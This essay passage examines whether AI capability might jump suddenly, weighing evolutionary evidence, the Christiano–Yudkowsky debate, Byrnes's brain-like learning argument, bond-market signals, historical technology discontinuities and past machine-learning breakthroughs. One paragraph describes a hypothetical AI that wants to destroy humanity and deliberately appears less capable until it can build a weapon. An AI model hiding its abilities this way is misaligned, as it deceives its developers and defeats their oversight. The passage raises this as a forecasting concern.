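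Other clever animals provide some evidence about how much luck it takes to evolve intelligence. The selection effect guarantees that each step on the way to humans happened at least once, but not that any happened twice. Our last common ancestor with the octopus was a tiny worm that lived at least 560 million years ago, yet octopuses also evolved good memories and tool use. So did crows, whose line split from ours about 300 million years ago. One crow, Betty, bent a straight wire into a hook to lift out a bucket of food. Biologists call the independent evolution of similar traits convergent evolution. These cases suggest that getting from a worm's nervous system to a crow's intelligence doesn't take extraordinary luck.

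Convergent evolution doesn't show how hard the first and last steps toward human intelligence were. The ancestral worm may have evolved by luck, with some hidden feature that its descendants needed to evolve intelligence. No other animal has reached the human level, perhaps because the last step is hard, or because the first species to take it prevents others from doing the same.

The timing of evolution provides a little more evidence. If people had an hour to pick five locks, and we heard only from those who succeeded, they would report similar times for a lock that normally takes ten hours and one that normally takes a million years, because they had to open both within the hour. On average, they would have opened the hard locks at fairly even intervals over the hour. Likewise, if human intelligence needed several steps that each normally take longer than a planet stays habitable, those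 steps should be spread over Earth's history.

If there were seven hard steps and the last came 4.5 billion years after Earth formed, the chance that any of the other six also fell within the last six million years would be about 0.8 per cent. Shulman and Bostrom therefore conclude that at most one hard step has happened since our ancestors split from those of chimpanzees.

Yudkowsky goes further, arguing that the change from *Australopithecus* to humans was too quick to be a hard step. That doesn't follow, because the last hard step will often be recent, since the people who ask about it appear soon afterwards. Apes, crows or octopuses might have been ready for that step for a very long time without taking it. Shulman lists a hard step from their level to ours as one of three ways to interpret the evidence from clever animals.

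Even if the step was easy for evolution, repeating evolution's search would take an enormous amount of computation. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that simulating a billion years of animal nervous systems within one year would take between 10³¹ and 10⁴⁴ calculations a second. The fastest supercomputer in 2012 could perform 10¹⁶. Engineers could greatly reduce the computation needed by selecting only for intelligence, but nobody knows by how much.

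A step that was hard for evolution may be easy for engineers. Evolution has hardly ever produced a freely rotating wheel, because the intermediate forms are less fit, but engineers make wheels easily. The selection effect also doesn't weaken Yudkowsky's claim about the size of the gain. If the step from apes to humans was a rare accident, it is weaker evidence that AI researchers will soon find a similar step, but it is still evidence that they could gain a great deal if they did.

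## Would researchers and investors already have found a large gain?

An AI company that makes its model more useful can charge more for it within weeks, so a failed search by companies ought to be stronger evidence than a failed search by evolution. The best-known version of this argument is the one Christiano made in 2018:

1. Many people are trying to build very capable AI, and they expect to profit from it.
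2. A slightly worse version is easier to build, so it becomes possible earlier.
3. A slightly worse version would still be extremely valuable.
4. So somebody will build the slightly worse version first.
5. The same is true of the version before that, so a large gain comes at the end of a series of smaller ones.

Suppose a system costing $20 billion will be possible in six months, and a company could build a weaker one today for $10 billion that would earn $3 billion a month. A company that waits for the better system gives up $18 billion in revenue, and a rival that doesn't wait will collect it. Christiano applies this reasoning even to an AI that could take over the world. He argues that six months earlier, someone could have spent half as much on an AI that would transform the world but not take it over.

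The argument allows for enormous gains if they come in steps, but it works only when somebody profits from each step. Batteries for electric cars meet this condition. Several firms compete to make them, buyers can check how far a car goes on one charge, and engineers can improve last year's design a little at a time. A battery that adds 5 per cent to the range is worth more money. Progress can come all at once when partial progress is worth nothing, as with a toll bridge that earns no money until it is finished. It can also come all at once if a firm has no rivals and releases several improvements together, or if nobody can measure the improvement well enough to pay for it.

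Christiano accepts that progress can jump in neglected fields. When he and Yudkowsky debated this in 2021, they discussed AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the best human Go players, as an example. Christiano attributed the jump to a large laboratory taking over from the individual programmers who had set the earlier records. Even so, he put it at only a few years of progress, and he expected fewer such cases once companies had invested trillions of dollars in AI. A single project might suddenly start working when somebody tells its developers about a standard trick, but the leading projects have already made the easy improvements.

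This last step is weaker than it looks. The leading projects probably use most known tricks, but the dispute is over tricks that nobody has discovered yet.

### When the weaker version hardly matters

Yudkowsky replies that a precursor can exist without having much effect. An hour before the first nuclear reactor in Chicago sustained a chain reaction, it was a reactor that almost could. In a reactor, each neutron that splits an atom releases more neutrons, some of which split further atoms. What matters is how many neutrons each one leads to in the next round, on average. Start with 1,000 neutrons and run 10,000 rounds:

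- At 0.999 per neutron, there is probably not a single neutron left.
- At 1.001 per neutron, there are about 22 million.

The two designs differ by 0.2 per cent. If self-improving AI works like this, a system with nearly all the necessary technology might achieve almost nothing.

Astral Codex Ten doubts the comparison because neutrons disappear but a discovery about AI doesn't, so a system that makes one small improvement a year still makes progress. Christiano replies that slow versions of the process will come before fast ones. If some AI could improve itself to overwhelming power in a day, an AI built years earlier could have done it in a month, and would have reached that power first.

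The reactor also illustrates this reply. At 1.0001 new neutrons per neutron, the number of neutrons doubles about every 6,900 rounds. At 1.001, it doubles about every 690. So there is a stage of slow growth between no growth and fast growth, and the faster the builders pass through it, the less warning it gives. The reactor's operators could pass through it in minutes by pulling out a control rod. AI developers usually need months to train a much larger model, but a change to the software could be much quicker.

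Yudkowsky also points to Bitcoin, noting that nobody had launched a cryptocurrency a year earlier with 95 per cent of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. Bitcoin is a good example of an invention without a successful precursor, but for several years it was itself the weaker version, small and hard to use. Anyone watching would have had plenty of time to notice it, and that warning is most of what forecasters want from a precursor.

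His point about regulation is more serious, because it affects whether partial success makes money. Yudkowsky says researchers can already design a vaccine in a day and the rest of the wait is for permission to sell it, so an AI that designs one in an hour adds little. He thinks that in much of the economy, extra cleverness goes unrewarded unless there is enough of it to get round the rules. An electronic currency 10 per cent better than the old ones would still have been illegal, whereas Bitcoin was hard to shut down. In industries like this, income could stay flat for years while the technology improves, and then rise abruptly.

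Christiano replied that factories, solar panels, robots and computer chips leave plenty of room for ordinary improvements, and that it would be strange if every country blocked them all. This is convincing for software, which companies can usually sell without anyone's permission, but less so for medicine and housing.

A precursor might also hide its abilities. Astral Codex Ten describes an AI that wants to destroy humanity and is getting smarter every month, but can't yet build the weapon it needs. Its best strategy is to seem less capable than it is until it can build one. People would then see a long period of slow progress followed by a disaster, even if the AI's real ability had risen smoothly. Competition between companies wouldn't protect against this, because companies can't react to progress they don't see.

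### Smooth on which graph?

Even if progress is smooth, it may be smooth only on a measure that nobody cares about. In another of Astral Codex Ten's examples, the perplexity of AI models on a standard test starts at 100 and falls by one point a year. The models are useless at 80 but can take over the world at 79, so the steady fall in perplexity would not have helped anyone predict the jump in what they can do.

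OpenAI's GPT-3 was a milder case. Matthew Barnett, a reader of Astral Codex Ten, pointed out that the GPT models had mostly continued an existing trend in perplexity. Gwern replied that no one could have used the trend to tell which perplexity score would make a model useful. Yudkowsky complained of a shell game in which people point to whichever measure turned out to improve smoothly, then promise that the abilities we care about will improve smoothly too.

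Christiano answered by letting Yudkowsky choose the measure. He offered to predict gradual progress in the money people pay for AI, the jobs it does, or its scores on any existing test. This was fair, because it removed the advantage of choosing a graph afterwards. In 2021 he guessed that Codex, OpenAI's early programming assistant, would quickly reach an income of less than 10 million dollars a year and then double it annually. Even from 10 million, five doublings would give only 320 million. Anthropic announced in December 2025 that its programming tool, Claude Code, was earning at a rate of a billion dollars a year, six months after its general release. Income from this kind of tool therefore grew much faster than Christiano guessed. But programmers had already been paying for weaker AI assistants for years, as his argument implies.

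Christiano and Yudkowsky eventually bet on whether an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano gave this about an 8 per cent chance and Yudkowsky at least 16. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that standard in July 2025. When something happens that one person thought twice as likely as another did, the odds that the first person has the better picture of the world should double. Someone who thought Christiano three times as likely to be right should now think him one and a half times as likely. But the bet was mainly about speed, and an AI can get good at mathematics quickly without a sudden jump in capability.

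Christiano was never certain of gradual progress anyway. Astral Codex Ten reports that he gave a fast takeoff about a one in three chance.

### Is research like a stock market?

The claim that companies would already have found any large gain resembles the efficient-market hypothesis. Under that hypothesis, a share's price already reflects the available information about the company, so nobody can reliably find bargains.

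Suppose a share sells for £10 and somebody who reads the accounts carefully works out that it is worth £12. This reader can keep buying shares until the price is close to £12. If the share is really worth £8, the reader can borrow shares, sell them at £10 and buy them back later for less. One well-informed person with enough money can therefore correct the price quickly, even if nobody else agrees.

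Suppose a researcher works out that a neglected training method would cut costs tenfold. There is no asset to buy that would turn this insight into a profit, so the researcher has to build the method or persuade an employer to. Someone who thinks the whole field is pursuing a bad idea is in an even worse position, because an idea can't be sold short. They could bet against an AI company's shares, but those might rise for unrelated reasons.

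Trials are also expensive. Suppose a full-scale trial of the method costs 100 million dollars and has a 5 per cent chance of success. If it works, the company that ran it will save a billion dollars before its rivals copy the method. On average the company gains 50 million from a trial that costs 100 million, so it sensibly refuses. But if nine rivals would each save a billion as well, the average gain to the whole industry is 500 million, so the trial is well worth running for the industry even though no single company can expect to profit from it.

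The comparison with a stock market works better for some improvements than others. If a change helps small models immediately, thousands of researchers can test it, because a small-scale trial might cost a thousand dollars. A change of this kind that still looks untried has probably failed somewhere. If a change helps only the largest models, a handful of companies can test it. Their researchers are likely to overlook the same things, because they studied at the same universities, read the same papers and often move between companies.

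AI companies can also keep a discovery secret more easily than investors can. When a well-informed investor buys shares, the price rises and everybody learns that somebody knows something, but a company that finds a better training method can keep quiet. A company that tries a method and fails also has little reason to tell its rivals, who may then waste money on the same failure.

Yudkowsky's book *Inadequate Equilibria* (2017) is about gains that people leave unclaimed because nobody has both the knowledge and the incentive to claim them. He describes how an ordinary light box didn't relieve his partner's winter depression. He wondered whether much more light would work, but couldn't find a study of it. So he bought over a hundred bulbs and hung them around the apartment, and the symptoms went away. One recovery at home is poor evidence about the treatment, but it is a better example of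 how little we can infer from a lack of studies. Nobody stood to make much money by showing that more bulbs help, so researchers may never have tested the idea, even though people would usually assume they had considered something so obvious and rejected it.

AI companies could get rich from a better training method, so this explanation works less well for them. But large rewards don't guarantee that competitors will catch up quickly. In the debate with Yudkowsky, Christiano estimated that Nvidia was selling its AI chips at ten times what they cost, and expected competition to reduce that mark-up. He also predicted that Nvidia's shares would do worse than those of other companies that stood to gain from AI. Rivals knew what they had to make and how much money was in it, but years later they still hadn't caught up, and in October 2025 Nvidia became the first company to be worth five trillion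 dollars.

### A learning method that nobody has found

Steven Byrnes expects the kind of gain that Christiano thinks unlikely. In *Foom & Doom 1* (2025), he predicts that language models will never lead to superintelligence, meaning AI that far outperforms people at nearly everything. He thinks that somebody will instead discover a different and fairly simple way of learning, similar to the one in the human cortex. His guesses about what happens next are extreme:

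| | Byrnes's guess |
|---|---|
| Time until superintelligence | Probably 5 to 25 years |
| Hardware needed to train a human-level system | Something like one gaming graphics card |
| Research needed to get from the first impressive results to superintelligence | 0 to 30 person-years |
| Time from seeming irrelevant to superintelligence | 0 to 2 years |

Byrnes asks why nobody has found this method already, and concedes that sudden breakthroughs that could have happened many years earlier are rare in profitable technologies. He offers a few exceptions, including Bitcoin and wheeled suitcases. Suitcases are a poor example, because inventors had the idea long before many customers wanted it. He is less sure whether nuclear chain reactions count, since they couldn't be developed until physicists understood the nucleus, but he says progress in AI may also depend on some understanding that researchers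 don't yet have.

His other example is the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers. When Byrnes wrote, nobody had won the long-standing million-dollar prize for a proof. "I guess it's hard," he wrote, but he added that a hard problem may still have a short and elegant solution. Byrnes also expects language models to remain research aids, comparable to a search engine or a programming library. If they do more than that, they might find the new learning method themselves, but Byrnes says his worries about what follows would be much the same.

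Byrnes's strongest argument is based on the cortex, which consists of about a hundred million similar units, each with roughly six layers of neurons. Neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories about what the layers do, and none has produced a simulation that can do what a cortex does. So the cortex seems to use at least one powerful way of learning that engineers haven't found, after decades of work and billions of dollars. A failed search has little effect on a belief this strong. If we are 99 per cent sure that such a method exists, and a search with a 90 per cent chance of finding it fails, we should still be about 91 per cent sure that it exists.

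But the cortex doesn't show that the missing method is far better than what engineers have. One commenter on the post argues that machine learning may have rediscovered many of the brain's tricks without anybody recognising them. The commenter also points out that researchers have built several alternatives to the transformer, the design behind most language models, that roughly match it but don't do much better. This might mean that the transformer is close to the best possible. Another commenter replies that all the alternatives may share a limit because they share an approach. As with the bad solvent, testing another design of the same kind won't show whether a different approach would do better.

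The most detailed objection comes from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, who thinks the question in its usual form is the weaker argument. In a comment on *Foom & Doom 1*, Greenblatt grants that a much better method may exist but expects an inefficient version of it to come first. That version would need a lot of compute, and developers could combine it with language models. Greenblatt expects somebody to use a far larger cluster to train a system that automates much of AI research, more than a year before anybody trains a superintelligence on a gaming card.

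Byrnes's own figures support this objection. The largest language models of 2022 took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, and he expects the finished method to need a thousandth of that. A version a thousand times less efficient would therefore need about as much compute as a company could already use in 2022. If an inefficient version works at all, large companies will have enough compute to train it long before anyone makes it efficient.

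Byrnes replies that a clumsy version of a brain-like system may not do anything impressive. Language models have an easy start because they imitate human writing, but he thinks a brain-like system would have to work things out for itself. He expects most of the effort to go into getting it to do anything language models can't, and by then it would be nearly finished. He also doubts that adding imitation would help, since a child who repeated every sentence without understanding it would learn less.

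This point has some merit, because language models have raised the standard for partial success. In 2015, a program that could hold a simple conversation would have drawn wide attention. Today investors would ignore it, even if the method behind it were promising. A new method might therefore have to improve for years without earning money. Byrnes compares its probable position to that of a niche research field with a few commercial uses and some enthusiastic supporters.

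The result might still not be a jump. If the new method starts far behind language models but improves faster, the best available AI will be a language model until the new method catches up. Progress will then be faster, but there will have been no sudden gain. A jump would require the new method to go from well behind to well ahead before anybody used it. Christiano considered this possibility in 2021 and bet that people would start using a new competitor while it was still slightly worse than the old one.

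Commenters also argue about whether a brain-like method could be nearly useless until it was complete. One points out that evolution built the brain in small steps, and each step presumably had to help. If there were twenty important innovations, an AI with ten of them should already be useful for something. Another replies that engineers may not add the parts in the same order. The steam engine developed gradually from cruder engines that worked, but somebody who copies a modern one piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place. This is a good answer if AI researchers copy the brain, but at present they mostly work more as evolution did, by keeping whatever improves their results.

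The failures so far may also be less informative than they seem, because enough computing power to succeed has only recently become affordable. One commenter estimates that a human brain does very roughly 3 × 10²³ FLOP of computation in a lifetime, which now costs about 200,000 dollars and may cost 30,000 in five years. The fastest supercomputer of 2012 would have needed more than six months to do it. If a brain-like method needs anything close to that much, hardly anybody could have tested one properly until recently. But once thousands of people can afford the test, each year without success should be stronger evidence than a decade of earlier failures.

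Byrnes has since studied how language models became cheaper to train, and says he stands by the post. Greenblatt's objection seems stronger, mainly because so many companies now have enough computing power to make a clumsy version of the method useful. The objection is a reason to expect some warning, possibly only a year or two, but not to think that the method doesn't exist.

### Do investors expect AI to transform the economy?

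Even investors who know nothing about training methods have a reason to notice if AI is about to transform the economy. In *AGI and the EMH* (2023), Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish looked at interest rates for signs that investors expected this. People who expect to be far richer in ten years have less reason to save now and more reason to borrow. People who expect AI to kill them also have little reason to save. If many investors expected either outcome, borrowers would have to offer higher interest to attract savings. Because long-term interest rates were low after adjusting for inflation, Chow and colleagues concluded that investors overall did not expect transformative AI, good or bad, within thirty years.

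We can gauge the strength of this evidence by imagining a bond that pays out in thirty years. If transformative AI has arrived by then, the owner will be either immensely rich or dead, so the payment will be worth almost nothing to them. Investors who think this has a 20 per cent chance should pay a fifth less for the bond, which raises its annual return over the thirty years by only about 0.75 percentage points. A 50 per cent chance raises it by about 2.3 points, and a 90 per cent chance by about 8.

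Low interest rates were therefore good evidence that investors weren't confident of transformative AI. They were only weak evidence against investors seeing a one in five chance of it, because government borrowing and an ageing population can easily shift rates by three quarters of a percentage point.

Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi avoided some of this difficulty in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (2025) by studying American bonds around the release of major AI models in 2023 and 2024. Long-term interest rates typically fell and stayed lower for weeks. If the releases caused this, investors came away expecting slower growth or thinking an extreme outcome less likely. We would expect rates to rise if each new model had persuaded investors that a transformation was coming.

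But investors can only account for what somebody already knows or suspects. A training method that nobody at the AI companies has thought of would surprise bond traders too, so interest rates are better evidence about whether people expect a jump than about whether one will happen.

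## How often have technologies jumped far ahead of their trends?

Another way to judge whether a jump is likely is to count how often technologies have jumped before. AI Impacts tried this with 38 trends, from the height of buildings to the price of books. Grace reported in 2020 that ten events had each clearly put at least one trend more than a century ahead of schedule:

| Event | What improved | Years ahead of trend |
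|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Height of the tallest structure | Over 1,000 |
| *Great Eastern*, 1850s | Size of the largest ship | About 400 |
| First Atlantic telegraph cable, 1858 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
| Second Atlantic telegraph cable, 1866 | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Greatest height reached by a man-made object | 227 |
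| First non-stop Atlantic flight, 1919 | Speed of crossing the Atlantic | 351 |
| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest bridge span | Over 100 |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Explosive power per kilogram | About 7,000 |
| First intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of sending a weapon across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| Ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

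Another five events were clearly between ten and a hundred years ahead of their trends. A further 48 looked like jumps, but the earlier trends were too short or erratic for anyone to be sure.

The superconductor shows how the researchers got these numbers. A superconductor is a material that carries electricity with no resistance once it is cold enough. Physicists found the first one in 1911, and by 1986 the record temperature had risen to 35 kelvin (−238°C), at an average of 0.41 kelvin a year. In 1987 a new ceramic worked at 93 kelvin. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in the maximum superconducting temperature* compares that gain with the earlier rate:

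(93 − 35) / 0.41 ≈ 141 years

One year had passed since the last record, so the new material came 140 years early. Subtracting the elapsed time means that a discovery scores zero if it only puts a trend back on course after a century-long stall.

The answer also depends on which trend the new point is compared with. Another material reached 105 kelvin the same year. The extra 12 kelvin would equal 29 years of progress at the old rate, but AI Impacts counted them as ten years because by then it was using a steeper trend.

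### Why hadn't these things happened already?

Superconductors are the most awkward case for the sceptic. Physicists had been raising the record temperature for 75 years, and the leading theory seemed to put the limit at around 30 kelvin. In 1986 a ceramic containing oxygen passed that limit, although people expected superconductors to be alloys. If most researchers were trying alloys, they learned little about ceramics from their failures, like the hundred laboratories with the same solvent. Once somebody had tried the right kind of material, others found better ones, and the record passed 130 kelvin within seven years. The first discovery didn't need a giant budget. Of the ten events, this one looks most like a large gain that a whole research field had missed.

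Nuclear weapons brought the largest jump in the table. Over about a thousand years, explosives had improved from half the power of TNT per kilogram to about twice. The first nuclear weapons had about 4,500 times the power of TNT per kilogram. Grace (2015), in *What's up with nuclear weapons?*, attributes the jump mainly to physics. Nuclear reactions typically release about a hundred thousand times as much energy per kilogram as chemical ones, and even the weakest nuclear fuel releases more than a thousand times as much as the best chemical fuel.

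Grace also argued that the first bomb could not have been weak, because a chain reaction needs a minimum amount of material. A reader objected that a badly made bomb can fizzle, and that the United States later built a nuclear weapon with the power of only ten tons of TNT. But a weak bomb would have come first only if it had been much easier to make, and even a weak bomb needed nuclear material, which was extremely scarce in 1945.

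From about 1939, physicists mostly came to believe that nuclear weapons were possible, and the United States then spent about $23 billion, in 2018 dollars, building them. Before that, nobody had looked for a way to build one and failed, so their absence in 1930 was no evidence that they were impossible.

One version of the sceptic's argument allows for jumps like this, as long as they are expensive. Suppose a new weapon would be worth £100 million to an army, and the cost of developing it falls a little every year. The army will start in the first year that the cost drops below £100 million, so the weapon may be far better than earlier ones but will be barely worth what it cost. Grace (2015), in *Were nuclear weapons cost-effective explosives?*, notes that nuclear weapons seem to fit, since they were powerful and very expensive. Grace still rejects the explanation, because nobody had considered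 the project a few years earlier and found it too expensive.

The plane that flew the Atlantic in 1919 averaged about four times the speed of the fastest liner, but this jump needed neither new physics nor an overlooked idea. Steamships had been getting faster gradually, and *Evolution of Powered Transatlantic Passenger Modes* gives crossing times of more than ten days in the late 1830s and about six by the 1870s. Aeroplanes had also been improving gradually since 1903, but none of their gains in speed showed up in the Atlantic record until they could fly the whole distance, about 1,600 miles. The 1919 flight therefore added sixteen years of improvement to the record at once.

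Grace calculates that if the Wright brothers' first plane had been able to cross the Atlantic in 1903, at its top speed of 30 miles an hour, it would have been about six years ahead of the ships, which is too little to count as a jump.

Anyone who followed both the speed and the range of aeroplanes could have predicted the 1919 record. The intercontinental missile's record was predictable too. A missile coasts for most of its flight, like a thrown ball, so it has to start out at about 7,000 knots to cross the Atlantic. Planes were far slower than that, so the first such missile was going to break the record by a huge margin unless planes sped up enormously before it arrived.

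The Paris Gun was a different sort of case because its altitude record was a by-product. German engineers built it to frighten Parisians from 75 miles away, and it sent shells 25 miles up. Armies could perhaps have built one earlier but had no good reason to, since it was inaccurate, its shells carried little explosive, and its barrel wore out quickly. The long wait for the record is therefore poor evidence that it was hard to achieve.

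AI Impacts found a hint of the same thing in Atlantic crossings. When shipping lines competed for an unofficial speed title, the record rose in small steps. Once planes took over, people seem to have cared less about the record, and the steps became larger. In 1979, someone set a record for subsonic planes in an aircraft from 1965, apparently without much planning.

So most of these jumps are consistent with the claim that people quickly find what they are looking for. In several cases nobody was looking, and in others the searchers lacked one necessary ability. Superconductors are the main exception, and even one exception in ten means that a long search by experts doesn't rule out a jump.

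### A sample chosen for its jumps

The researchers searched for large jumps to learn how easy they are to find. According to AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, they gathered around ninety suggestions by asking on Facebook and Quora and by searching Google Images for graphs with sudden rises. They also offered rewards of $50 to $500 for strong examples, as Discover's *Making Sure AI's Rapid Rise Is No Surprise* reported. They then investigated the cases they could find data for, and tried to avoid measures that would jump for uninteresting reasons, such as the number of live fish in Times Square.

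Looking for trends with jumps is a bad way to learn how common jumps are, just as asking friends to name the tallest person they know is a bad way to estimate average height. Twelve of the 38 trends, or 32 per cent, had at least one clear jump of a century or more. AI Impacts calls such figures a loose upper bound for similar trends, partly because the researchers didn't cover every trend's whole history and may have missed some jumps. The trends also overlap, and the Pyramid of Djoser accounts for three of the twelve because it was ahead on three measures of building height that were identical at the time.

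In *Added techprior database*, the forecaster Sempere (2020) examined 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list of histories, a sample that wasn't chosen for its jumps. The list includes candles, condoms, radar and perpetual motion machines. After reading about each one, mostly on Wikipedia, Sempere thought that 19 had jumped, 13 might have, and 18 probably hadn't. Twelve of the 32 actual or possible jumps seemed big, including those in aviation, printing and aluminium.

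These were quick judgements without measured trends, and someone interested in jumps may see too many. Sempere guessed that a third of the twelve would still count as jumps after closer study, which leaves four of the 50 technologies, or 8 per cent. A little evidence supports that guess. AI Impacts had already studied eight of the 50 and found a large, clear jump in three, whereas Sempere thought nearly all eight had made big jumps.

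The two counts also treat a technology's first appearance differently. Three of Sempere's twelve jumped when they first appeared: nuclear weapons, spaceflight and a method for copying DNA. AI Impacts does not count a measure's first rise from zero. Nuclear weapons are still in its table because they also improved an older measure, explosive power per kilogram.

### Which measure should count?

Nuclear weapons hardly improved explosive power per dollar. AI Impacts' *Effect of nuclear weapons on historic trends in explosives* estimates that an early bomb cost about $16,800 for each ton of TNT it could replace, in 2014 dollars, while a ton of TNT cost about $10,400. Including a share of the development costs raises the nuclear figure to about $111,000. The comparison is rough, because the price of TNT leaves out the rest of a conventional bomb, but it shows no sign of a 7,000-year jump.

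The size of the jump from the first Atlantic telegraph depends just as much on the measure. For a message of 140 characters, the jump was 2,085 years. But the telegraph took 16 hours to send 98 words, so a ship was faster for any message of more than about 1,400 words.

People can make almost any event look sudden or gradual by choosing the measure afterwards. In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) argue that prominent disputes about AI's future are largely philosophical disagreements about the history of technology rather than factual ones about the machines. For example, two people could agree on every fact about the telegraph cable and still disagree about whether it was a jump. They could avoid some of this disagreement by settling on a measure beforehand, as Christiano offered to do with Yudkowsky.

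Measures that matter more to people may jump less. Sixteen of AI Impacts' trends were for a single feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, and they averaged 4.6 jumps of ten years or more, counting unclear jumps. The other 22 trends averaged 0.7. Six trends came closer to measuring what a product is for, such as how much cotton a worker could clean in a day, and none had a jump of a century. But six is a very small sample, and even if 30 per cent of such trends had a jump that large, there would be a 12 per cent chance of finding none in six.

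A technology's fame is also a poor guide to whether it jumped ahead of its trend. Penicillin caused no sudden drop in American deaths from syphilis, partly because doctors already had a drug that worked nearly as well, though it was horrible to take. After the printing press appeared, the doubling time of book production fell from 104 years to 43. Growth became faster, but the researchers had figures only for every fifty or hundred years, so they couldn't identify a clear jump.

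A further objection is that some of these jumps were jumps in spending. The Manhattan Project, which built the first nuclear weapons, cost roughly 1 per cent of a year's American output, spread over a few years. If a government suddenly spends a hundred times as much on a problem, fast progress doesn't show that anyone had overlooked a cheap improvement. The jump is just as real for someone who has to prepare for the result, but a forecaster should estimate the chance of a spending jump separately. Large budgets are easier to foresee than discoveries, and they can't keep multiplying, since a project that already uses 1 per cent of a country's output cannot grow a hundredfold.

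### A base rate for forecasters

For a technology not chosen for its jumps, 8 per cent is a reasonable starting estimate of the chance that it ever has a clear jump of a century or more. AI Impacts' 32 per cent is better used as a rough ceiling.

Both counts suggest a rate of about 0.1 per cent a year, but they differ more on technologies that did jump. AI Impacts averaged over its 38 trends, some of which go back thousands of years. For trends with at least one large, clear jump, its figure is 0.2 per cent a year. Sempere found that big jumps came after 88 years on average, counting from 1750 or from the technology's start if that was later, and leaving out printing. That is about 1 per cent a year for technologies that jump at all, and roughly a tenth of technologies do, which makes the overall rate about 0.1 per cent.

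Jumps have also been more common in modern times. All but one of the ten events happened after 1850, and together those nine caused 11 jumps in the 38 trends. If every trend had run from 1850 to 2015, that would be

11 / (38 × 165) ≈ 0.18 per cent a year.

Several of these trends cover less time, so their true rate is somewhat higher. But the researchers chose them because they looked abrupt, so 0.1 per cent a year, or 1 per cent a decade, is still a defensible estimate for one ordinary measure.

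A jump in at least one of many measures is much more likely than a jump in a particular one. If 50 unrelated measures each have a 0.1 per cent chance of jumping in any year, there is about a 39 per cent chance that at least one will jump within ten years. The chance that a particular measure will jump in that time is only about 1 per cent, and this is the figure that applies to a forecast about that measure.

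The chance of a jump also depends on whether we are asking about next year or about how a gain will arrive, if it does. Large, clear jumps produced about 14 per cent of all the progress in an average trend. So if we already expect a measure to reach some distant level, the chance that a jump will carry it past that level is closer to one in seven than one in a thousand, though the 14 per cent figure is also biased upwards.

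Sempere used judgement to raise the estimates for AI to a 30 per cent chance of a large, clear jump, with perhaps a 2 per cent chance each year if there is to be one, and expected to revise these figures. A bigger problem is that the historical rates come mostly from measures that had been improving slowly. Explosives had taken a thousand years to become four times as powerful, so a jump equal to a century of progress was small. If AI software doubles in efficiency every year, as Davidson estimated, a century of progress is a factor of about 10³⁰. We can doubt a jump that large without a historical base rate, and the base rate doesn't cover smaller gains, such as a tenfold saving in training costs.

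## Why did some large gains in machine learning go unfound for years?

Machine learning researchers occasionally find efficiency gains of about tenfold. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, wrote in 2025 that every leading AI company regularly finds ways to get more out of its compute, in a passage quoted in Steven Byrnes's *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*. Many of these discoveries multiply the effect of the compute by about 1.2, he wrote, some double it, and once in a while one multiplies it by 10.

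Outsiders can't check private discoveries. But four large gains became public, and researchers could have made at least three of them somewhat earlier.

### Two graphics cards in a bedroom

In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, a graduate student in Toronto, trained a neural network called AlexNet to recognise photographs, using a computer with two graphics cards in his bedroom at his parents' house (Hsu 2025, *CHM Releases AlexNet Source Code*). He and his colleagues Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton entered it in ImageNet, a yearly contest for programs that label pictures. AlexNet got 16.4 per cent of them wrong, while every other team in the contest's first three years got at least 25 per cent wrong.

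AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* puts the jump at three years of progress if we measure the error rate itself, four if we use its logarithm, and six if we use its reciprocal. The trend is based on only two earlier contests, so none of these figures is precise.

In 1986 Hinton and two colleagues showed how to train networks of several layers by backpropagation, which works backwards from the error in the output to adjust each layer. AlexNet came 26 years later, but for most of that time nobody could have trained a network that large. In *Deep Big Simple Neural Nets Excel on Handwritten Digit Recognition*, Cireşan, Meier and colleagues (2010) asked "Why is there no literature on this?" about simply training big, plain networks to read digits.

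The researchers had good answers to why it hadn't happened already. Deep networks hadn't seemed to work better than shallow ones, and training a big one could take months on an ordinary processor. Their best network took 114.5 hours to train on a graphics card that sped up the main calculations 40 times, so it would have needed about six months without the card. Until 2007, the only way to use such a card for anything besides graphics was to translate the problem into graphics operations.

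The labelled photographs came later still, when Fei-Fei Li's group at Stanford finished the ImageNet collection in 2009. It was several orders of magnitude larger than any earlier collection. So all the necessary parts had existed for about three years when AlexNet won.

Independent attempts were missing in those three years. Almost none of the leading papers on computer vision used neural networks. There were precursors, though. *High-Performance Neural Networks for Visual Object Classification* (Cireşan, Meier and colleagues, 2011) reported the best published results on three small image datasets, and the same group's network, DanNet, won four contests that year. Hsu says these wins didn't move the field because the datasets were small.

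A better approach can also look hardly better on a small dataset. On handwritten digits, the plain network of 2010 misread 35 out of 10,000, while the best earlier method misread 39. A difference of four digits gave vision researchers little reason to abandon their own methods, though a similar approach would soon cut errors on ImageNet by a third.

### The bet that richer companies didn't make

The method behind GPT-3 was already public, but rivals didn't want to spend so much on it. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) describes a model with 175 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), ten times as many as any earlier language model that used all its parameters at every step. After seeing a few examples of a new task, GPT-3 could sometimes do it about as well as systems trained specially for it.

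Google had far more money than OpenAI, yet the largest model in its T5 family had 11 billion parameters, according to *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023). The idea of building a bigger model was no secret, but Gwern recalls in *The Scaling Hypothesis* that many people expected the returns from extra size to diminish or even turn negative. The actual returns surprised most people, including Gwern.

Testing that belief was expensive. Training takes about six arithmetic steps per parameter for every token, which is a fragment of text, so:

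compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Training GPT-3 on about 300 billion tokens took roughly 3 × 10²³ FLOP. Nobody could run that experiment a hundred times to see whether it usually worked, and a large laboratory with many other promising projects could easily decide not to run it at all.

Within two years of the result, three rival groups had trained larger models, the biggest with 530 billion parameters. Gwern describes researchers hurrying to say they had predicted the result all along.

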